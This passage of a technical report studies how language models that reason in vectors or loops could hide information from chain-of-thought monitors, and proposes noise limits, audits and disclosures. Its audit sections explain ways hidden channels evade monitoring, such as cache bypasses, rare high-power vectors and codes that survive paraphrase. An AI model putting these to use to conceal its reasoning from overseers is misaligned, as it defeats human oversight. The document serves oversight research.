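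Suppose a model has 26 layers and writes 1,000 tokens. With or without the feedback, the longest path from the first step to the last goes through about 26,000 layers. In an ordinary transformer, that path has to pass through the sampled tokens, so no unread stretch is longer than 26 layers. In the full-bandwidth transformer, a path can follow the hidden states and bypass every token, so the longest unread stretch is about 26,000 layers.

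### Looping layers is not the same as passing soft tokens

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it produces each token. Running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 layers once. If the whole stack runs k times, the opaque depth is k times as large.

This makes each step longer, but normally only a token returns to the bottom layer, as in an ordinary transformer. With soft tokens and continuous thoughts, the unread paths grow longer as the model generates more. The table applies Redwood's rule to 1,000 generated tokens or thoughts, where D is the depth of one pass through the layers.

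| Design | What returns to the bottom layer | Longest unread path |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | a token | D |
| Looped transformer, k loops | a token | kD |
| New tokens with no human meaning | a private token | 1,000D |
| Soft tokens | a mixture of embeddings | 1,000D |
| Coconut | a hidden state | 1,000D |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | a hidden state and a token | 1,000D |

The row for private tokens describes a real case of the card puzzle. Each private token carries about as many bits as an ordinary token, and a log would record it perfectly, but people couldn't read the log.

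Some looped transformers are an important exception because their loops share one key-value cache. The first loop at a new token can then read what the last loop computed at earlier tokens, so information can return to the first loop without becoming text. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the depth of these models grows with the number of tokens. An auditor of a looped model should therefore check whether its loops share a cache.

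### The dispute over Astra

Looped transformers became a public controversy on 1 September 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to Hashim, an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development said that OpenAI's Astra used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Ryan Greenblatt, an author of Redwood's measure, wrote that this, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

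Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that the model was looped. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that Pachocki also thinks monitoring chains of thought could get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the move "potentially reckless". Several of the experts Kahn quotes worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki was an author of the 2025 paper that gave the warning and asked developers to report on monitorability.

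Some coverage blurred the difference between looping and reasoning in vectors. For example, Chivers (2026) explained "neuralese" when introducing the model in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*. But the reports about Astra describe extra computation within each step, not soft tokens or hidden states passing from one token to the next.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far shallower than a model with 1,000 continuous thoughts. Sheffield and colleagues think it could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's models just before it, because those models may have been shallower than GPT-4. At the historical rate, depth would take more than three years to double. Outsiders can't check any of this, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth either.

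OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap comes from Astra's shorter chains, which leave out evidence a monitor needs, and the gap narrows when Astra writes more. Monitors given only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors given everything generally did worse.

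Two other results bear on hidden computation:

- The UK's AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without a chain of thought. On a scale measured in minutes of work, Astra reached 30.9 and Sol 3.6.
- OpenAI told the models to follow odd rules in their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. With chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra managed this 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%.

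Some evidence was reassuring. OpenAI gave Astra secret mathematics problems to solve during coding work, chosen to need at least 1,000 tokens each. A monitor that saw both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught it every time. Astra still seems to need text for long reasoning, as one would expect if its unread paths are only a few times longer than before.

It isn't clear whether looping caused the drop in monitorability. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain the change in control over the chain of thought, but that statement doesn't cover the drop in monitorability or the jump in what Astra can do without writing. OpenAI also found that control and the ability to work without writing rose together. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear, but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth playing a significant role. Better training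 could also explain much of the change. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to compare models trained in the same way with and without the loops.

Astra and DiffusionGemma suggest that depth is a poor measure of monitorability. If its vectors are counted as unreadable, DiffusionGemma has up to 28.6 times the depth of Gemma 4, yet it was about as easy to monitor in the limited tests available. Astra's depth probably rose by a factor of three at most, but its monitorability fell substantially. Depth limits how much serial reasoning a model could hide, but a model may hide much less than that, or may need very little hidden reasoning to do something harmful.

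### What developers could disclose

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies for three things:

1. Regular reports on the opaque serial depth of their models, verified by an outside party. These should cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes.
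2. Regular publication of their evidence on monitorability, with outside experts who can see the full results and run experiments of their own.
3. A published policy on which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that such a design is still monitorable, and how they would trade monitorability against performance.

Redwood suggests that interviews with employees, plus a way for employees to report false statements to the verifier, could be enough without the verifier seeing the architecture. This would protect trade secrets, but it relies on employees being willing to speak up.

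Redwood also suggests that companies report depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated with the same method. That figure would have been much more useful than Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4, because anyone could calculate the open-weight model's depth. Companies would also have to list which states they counted as readable, because for DiffusionGemma that choice alone changes the calculated depth by a factor of 26.

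## Putting a guaranteed limit on the unreadable information

The tests described so far can't establish the most information a model could hide, because truncation, swaps, probes and translations all depend on the inputs the auditor chose. If a model uses a spare part of its vectors only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, a test set without that phrase will miss it. If an auditor checks 10,000 responses and finds no hidden messages, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 300 responses per million contain one. This also assumes that the auditor would have recognised a hidden message.

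A limit built into the channel doesn't depend on the inputs. If the software lets only one of 64 symbols through at each step, no training method, prompt or secret code can send more than 6 bits per step through that channel. This follows a general rule called the data processing inequality, under which C can't contain more information about A than B does if the only route from A to C runs through B. Chen and colleagues apply this rule to both written and latent reasoning. The auditor doesn't have to understand any secret code the model uses, but does have to check how the channel works and whether anything can bypass it.

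### Four ways to build a limit

The software adds random noise to each vector before the next step reads it. The Gaussian formula then gives the limit, if the software also caps the strength of the signal. Without a cap, the model could learn to send numbers so large that the noise no longer mattered. The noise must also be fresh each time, because a network could learn to subtract a fixed pattern.

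A **finite codebook** makes the model choose one entry from a fixed list, so the limit is the same as for a token from a vocabulary of that size.

**Coarse rounding** restricts each number to one of a few values. Keeping only the sign of each number in a 4,096-number vector still leaves 4,096 bits, about 240 times as many as a token carries. Rounding therefore gives a tight limit only if the vector also contains few numbers.

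**A text decoder** is a second network that turns each vector into text, and the next step receives only the text. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a small decoder that could serve this purpose. It recovers four tokens from a vector of 128 numbers with over 99.9% accuracy, even with noise of about 0.3 on each number. But the vector can hold more information than those tokens. If the noisy numbers have an average square of 1, the Gaussian formula gives a capacity of about 220 bits, while four tokens carry at most 72. So the text sets the limit only if the developer discards the vector after decoding it.

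| Limit | Example | Most bits per step | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4,096 numbers, signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01 | 29.4 | a stronger signal, or predictable noise |
| Codebook | one of 64 symbols | 6 | hidden states that pass alongside the symbol |
| Rounding | signs of 4,096 numbers | 4,096 | nothing, but the limit is loose |
| Text decoder | four tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072 | 68 | passing on the vector as well |

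Of the four, only the text decoder is meant to produce something people can read, and even its text could become a code for the hidden state. Sheffield and colleagues discuss having a separate model paraphrase the text before the next step reads it. Besides changing the wording, a strong paraphraser could replace a 20-digit number that had no apparent source with another random number, which would remove up to 66 bits. Generation would take much more compute, because the model would have to recompute its cached keys and values after each rewrite. A developer could still defeat the paraphraser by training a small model to encode bits in the meaning of the sentences, which paraphrasing would preserve.

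Sheffield and colleagues also suggest that tight limits could make hidden codes more likely. When a model can pass on very few tokens, training may reward it for packing as much as possible into each one. They don't know whether this argument outweighs the opposing ones.

### GRIP passes evidence through four noisy numbers

*GRIP* (Teng, 2026) uses a very narrow channel for a different purpose. Language models that search for documents often ignore what they find and answer from memory. GRIP gives the model the full question but passes the retrieved evidence through a channel with no room to repeat what the question already says.

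At each reasoning step, a search system finds a passage, and other networks pick out a short span and check that the passage supports it. A small network then compresses the span into four numbers, and the software adds Gaussian noise with variance 1. The main model, Llama-3-8B, reads the result as a single special token and writes the next line of reasoning. This process runs twice per question.

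If the four numbers also have an average square of 1, the limit is

(4/2) log₂(1 + 1/1) = 2 bits per step.

Teng gives the range as 2 to 4 bits. Reaching 4 bits would take a signal three times as powerful as the noise. The published equation for the vector doesn't show a step that holds the signal at a fixed strength, so an auditor would have to confirm that the running software includes one.

Teng also trained versions with wider and narrower channels and tested them on HotpotQA. The second column below shows the result of the same formula for each width.

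| Numbers in the vector | Limit per step | Accuracy | Estimated information about the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 74.2% | 0.31 bits |
| 4 | 2 bits | 76.5% | 0.47 bits |
| 8 | 4 bits | 75.1% | 1.82 bits |
| 16 | 8 bits | 72.8% | 4.73 bits |
| 4, without noise | 64 bits, at 16 bits per number | 74.0% | 2.38 bits |

Accuracy peaked at 2 bits. Extra capacity can lower accuracy because training doesn't always find the best use of a channel, even though a model could ignore the excess. Teng argues that the wider versions wasted their capacity on repeating the question. The differences in accuracy are larger than the variation between training runs, which was about half a point.

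Even two bits can matter a lot. When Teng replaced the four numbers with a random set from other examples, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 41.2%. Part of that drop may come from the wrong numbers misleading the model rather than from the loss of information, but either way an overseer can't dismiss a channel just because it is narrow.

The limit doesn't cover all the evidence, because GRIP also adds each chosen span to the context as text once the model has written its line of reasoning. Removing that text lowered performance by 8.2 points. An overseer can read the text, so it doesn't add to the illegible bandwidth. More importantly, GRIP's vector differs from a continuous thought because it describes a retrieved passage rather than the model's own earlier work. GRIP is good evidence that developers can train a large model around a channel of a few bits, but it doesn't show whether a model that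 feeds back its own thoughts could work with so few.

### Abstract Chain-of-Thought has few bits and no readable words

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) replaces written reasoning with a private vocabulary. Its method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds 64 new symbols that start with random embeddings and no meaning. The model writes up to 128 of them before answering in ordinary words. Each symbol carries at most 6 bits, so a full trace carries at most 768 bits, or 96 bytes.

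This was enough for Qwen3-8B to score 90.8% on MATH-500 using an average of 144 tokens, including the answer. With written reasoning and the same kind of reinforcement learning, it scored 92.6% using 1,671 tokens. In a separate test, shuffling the symbols lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, so their order matters too.

Yet nobody knows what the symbols mean. An auditor could save every trace exactly and learn only that, for example, the model uses the symbol F far more than any other. Ramji and colleagues suggest that the symbols could give monitors something new to study, and a list of 64 symbols is easier to study than a continuous vector. But until someone translates them, all 6 bits in each symbol could be unreadable. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a rule counting only bits would rate this method no worse than reasoning in English.

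Ramji and colleagues also retrained the model with vocabularies of 1 to 512 symbols, which in effect shows how performance changes with the number of bits allowed. With one symbol, the model can vary only the length of the trace, which gives it about 7 bits in total, while 512 symbols give it up to 1,152 bits. Scores rose with vocabulary size at first, then levelled off or fell slightly. On HotpotQA, they rose almost steadily up to 64 symbols and then declined.

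These figures limit only the information in the symbols themselves. The answer can also attend to the hidden states at the symbols' positions, and early training relies on this second path. During that stage, the symbols attend to a written solution, while the answer can attend to the symbols but not to the solution. In the first round, the software picks the symbols at random, so any information about the solution's content has to reach the answer through the hidden states. After training, the model no longer receives a written solution, but its cache still passes hidden states from the symbols to the answer.

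### Training finds room in a continuous channel

Image models show how a continuous channel can come to carry hidden information without anyone intending it. CycleGAN trains two networks together, for example one that turns aerial photographs into maps and one that does the reverse. Training rewards the first network for producing realistic maps, and rewards the pair for recovering the original photograph from the map. A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so the two goals conflict.

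*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports that the recovered photographs contained details that weren't visible in the map. One showed the exact pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed plain grey there. The network that made the map had hidden the details in rapid colour variations too faint for people to see. Adding noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map disrupted the recovery almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG prevented the recovery.

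As the sending network learned to encode information in fainter signals, the receiving network learned to detect them. As training went on, Chu and colleagues needed smaller and smaller changes to a map to make the receiving network produce a photograph of their choice. A language model could learn something similar if its developers rewarded it both for producing thoughts that look harmless when translated and for using those thoughts to solve problems.

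Adding noise during training can reduce hidden information but doesn't guarantee that none remains. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, retrained CycleGAN with noise added to the translated image before it reached the second network. On street scenes from a video game, this cut the recovered image's sensitivity to noise from 447 to 94 on their scale and made translations slightly more accurate. On aerial photographs, sensitivity fell only from 251 to 222.

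They also devised a rounding test. It replaces each pixel in the generated map with the nearest colour used in real maps, which should erase a faint signal but leave the map intact. If rounding makes the recovered photograph much worse, the map contained hidden information. On the aerial photographs, rounding increased the error by 21.8 for ordinary CycleGAN and by 12.3 after training with noise. The test detects hidden information but doesn't measure how much there is, and Bashkirova and colleagues say there is no direct way to measure the amount.

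The Gaussian formula suggests why a lot of hidden information may survive noise. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. If the hidden signal is a fifth as strong as the noise, each number can carry at most a small fraction of a bit, but the limit for the whole image is still about 5,600 bits.

An earlier experiment shows that the reward also matters. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) describes training agents to send each other messages. During training, each message was a continuous number, and the software added noise to it and then squashed it into the range from 0 to 1. In use, the software rounded each message to a single bit. The agents' messages clustered around the middle of the range when they trained without noise, but adding noise split the messages into two groups, one near each end,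 which amounts to a one-bit code. Foerster and colleagues calculated that noise with a standard deviation above 2 left only two messages that the receiver could reliably tell apart.

Weaker noise was enough only when the agents had no reason to send more. In one game, each agent had to tell its partner which of ten digits it saw, which takes four one-bit messages. When the agents could send all four, noise of 0.5 produced a clean code. When they could send only one, they packed extra information into the continuous number during training. Rounding the message in use removed that information, and their score was only about 70% of their training score. With enough noise, the agents sent one bit even when sending more would have helped.

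The agents also learned to push their messages towards the ends of the range, where the squashing function flattens out and noise hardly changes the result. A developer who wants a guaranteed limit should therefore cap the signal before adding the noise. They should not rely on a noise level just because it was strong enough on an earlier task.

### Noise on the unreadable part, with retraining

A full experiment would combine a readable log with a noise limit on everything the log leaves out. It would work as follows.

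1. At each step, log a legible rendering of the vector, such as the nearest token to a continuous thought or the eight most probable tokens in a soft token, with their weights.
2. Build a new vector from the log alone and subtract it from the original. The difference is the remainder.
3. If the remainder is longer than a fixed maximum, shrink it to that length. Then add fresh Gaussian noise.
4. Give the next step the vector built from the log and the noisy remainder as separate inputs, so that the noise doesn't damage the readable part.
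5. Retrain the model with this channel in place at several noise levels, and once with no remainder at all. Keep the noise on whenever the model runs.
6. Plot performance against the bits per step that each noise level permits.

Suppose a thought is (0.9, 0.3) and the nearest token is *left*, with embedding (1, 0). The software logs *left*, and the remainder is (−0.1, 0.3), whose length is about 0.32. If the maximum length is 0.2, the software shrinks the remainder to (−0.06, 0.19). It then adds noise of (0.5, −0.4), so the next step receives the embedding (1, 0) and the noisy remainder (0.44, −0.21).

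Anyone with the log can rebuild the first of these inputs exactly. Any information the next step receives through this channel beyond what is in the log must come from the noisy remainder, so the noise formula gives an upper bound on the channel's illegible bandwidth. This bound holds only if people can understand the logged tokens, because otherwise the bits in those tokens are illegible too.

The curve estimates how much unlogged information the tasks need, which is separate from the bound on how much the model can pass on. Suppose performance holds steady down to 30 bits per step and drops at 10. The tasks then seem to need between 10 and 30 bits per step that the log leaves out, although better training might reduce that number. If the developer releases the version trained at 30 bits, the guaranteed limit is 30 bits per step, even if the tasks need fewer. If performance holds steady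 with no remainder, the developer can remove the remainder and pass on only what the log contains.

The full experiment is our proposal, but researchers have already tried several of its parts. GRIP and Abstract Chain-of-Thought retrained models at several capacities, though neither split a vector into a readable part and a remainder. The truncation tests on DiffusionGemma came close to making that split, but they didn't retrain the model or add noise. Butt and colleagues trained soft tokens with Gaussian noise to help the model learn, not to limit hidden information. The CycleGAN studies combined noise with retraining, but they worked with images.

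### 4,096 numbers over 1,000 steps

Even with noise ten times as large as the signal (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01), the limit for a remainder of 4,096 numbers is 29.4 bits per step, or about 29,400 bits over 1,000 steps. The 1,000 tokens that the model writes alongside it carry at most 17,000 bits, so the unreadable part could carry more information than the text.

This happens because the receiver can combine thousands of numbers. Suppose the sender adds 1 to every number for *yes* and subtracts 1 for *no*, and the noise on each has a standard deviation of 10. The receiver can learn almost nothing from one number. But if it adds up 4,096 of them, the signal totals plus or minus 4,096, while the noise grows only to about 640 because most of it cancels out, so the receiver will almost never mistake a *yes* for a *no*.

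| Limit per step | Signal-to-noise ratio | Size of noise relative to signal | Limit over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.40 | 1.6 times | 1,000,000 bits |
| 100 bits | 0.034 | 5.4 times | 100,000 bits |
| 29.4 bits | 0.01 | 10 times | 29,400 bits |
| 10 bits | 0.0034 | 17 times | 10,000 bits |
| 1 bit | 0.00034 | 54 times | 1,000 bits |

A limit of 1 bit per step requires noise 54 times as large as the signal. With the same *yes* or *no* message, the receiver would then be right about 88% of the time at each step. Shortening the vector first, as GRIP does, is probably easier. With a vector of four numbers, a 1-bit limit requires noise only about 1.6 times as large as the signal.

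Even 1 bit per step adds up to 1,000 bits over 1,000 steps, as much as 59 tokens can carry. Keeping that total below 1 bit would take noise about 1,700 times as large as the signal, so the developer might as well remove the remainder. A limit on bits also doesn't limit hidden computation, as the card puzzle showed.

### Planted bit strings give a lower bound

The noise formula gives only a nominal capacity. An auditor can find a lower bound on the usable capacity by planting a random string and training the model to carry it.

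The prompt might contain a string of 64 random bits. The software then blocks later steps from attending to the prompt or to any cached states that depend on it. It also replaces the readable part of each vector with a readable part built from a fixed text, so only the rest of the vector can carry the string. Ten steps later, the model has to write out the string. Guessing would get each bit right half the time, so if the model recovers a bit more often than that, information about it must have passed through the unreadable part.

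The formula for the least information a monitor needs applies here too. A model that gets 90% of the planted bits right has received at least 34 of the 64 bits, or 3.4 per step. If the noise permits at most 10 bits per step, the usable capacity is between 3.4 and 10 bits per step. If the model failed to recover the string, that would prove little, because training may not have found a good code.

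This test can also reveal leaks. If the model recovers all 64 bits after a single step limited to 10 bits, either the information must be taking another path or the software isn't applying the noise correctly.

The cramming experiment of Kuratov and colleagues is similar, but an optimiser wrote the vector. The digit game of Foerster and colleagues is a small version in which networks learned both to send and to receive. Planting strings in a language model's own feedback vectors, under a known noise limit, is again our proposal. It measures what a model can do when trained for this task, so the result does not show how often the model hides information in normal use.

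### How an audit can go wrong

A channel can look unimportant if the test tasks are easy enough to solve without it. Coconut models solved ProsQA puzzles just as well without their thoughts, so a curve based on those puzzles would be flat all the way to zero bits. The auditor should include tasks on which removing the vectors is known to hurt performance, such as arithmetic for Coconut.

Skipping the retraining causes the opposite mistake, because distribution shift can make the missing information seem essential. A developer could then argue for a much looser limit than the tasks need.

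The most serious mistake is to limit one channel and leave another open, such as an unlimited cache that can carry information past a noisy vector. Sheffield and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one pass through the model computes thousands of bits and stores them in a cache, and the next several thousand passes only read them out. Each pass stays within the limit on bits, but the system behaves as if there were no limit. They suggest limiting the total bits passed on to a fixed fraction of the computation used, or preventing any one token from using far more computation than the average. They also warn about vectors that a model saves as long-term memory, vectors that agents send one another, and designs that update the model's weights while it works.

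A cap on average power can miss rare use of the remainder. If the software limits only the average over 1,000 steps, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, the model could send nothing for 999 steps and then send one vector with 1,000 times the average power allowed. That vector could carry about 7,100 bits, compared with 29.4 bits if the cap applied to every vector. Average benchmark scores can miss rare use in the same way.

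### What a report should contain

A developer who claims to have limited a model's unreadable information should publish enough for an outsider to check the claim:

- every path by which one step can affect a later one, including caches, saved memories and messages between agents, with a limit for each or a statement that it has none
- how the software enforces each limit: the length of the vector, the cap on the signal, the strength of the noise and where it enters, or the size of the codebook
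- the limit per step, the largest number of steps allowed, and the total for a whole response
- how the legible rendering works, and the evidence that people or monitors can understand it
- performance at each noise level after retraining, with the variation between training runs and separate results for the tasks that depend most on the vectors
- the number of planted bits the model recovered, and how much training it had for that test
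- whether the released model runs with exactly the same limits as the one tested, and what training it has had since
- whether the model learned from the outputs of another model with wider hidden channels, because Sheffield and colleagues warn that it could pick up ways of hiding messages in text that it wouldn't have found alone
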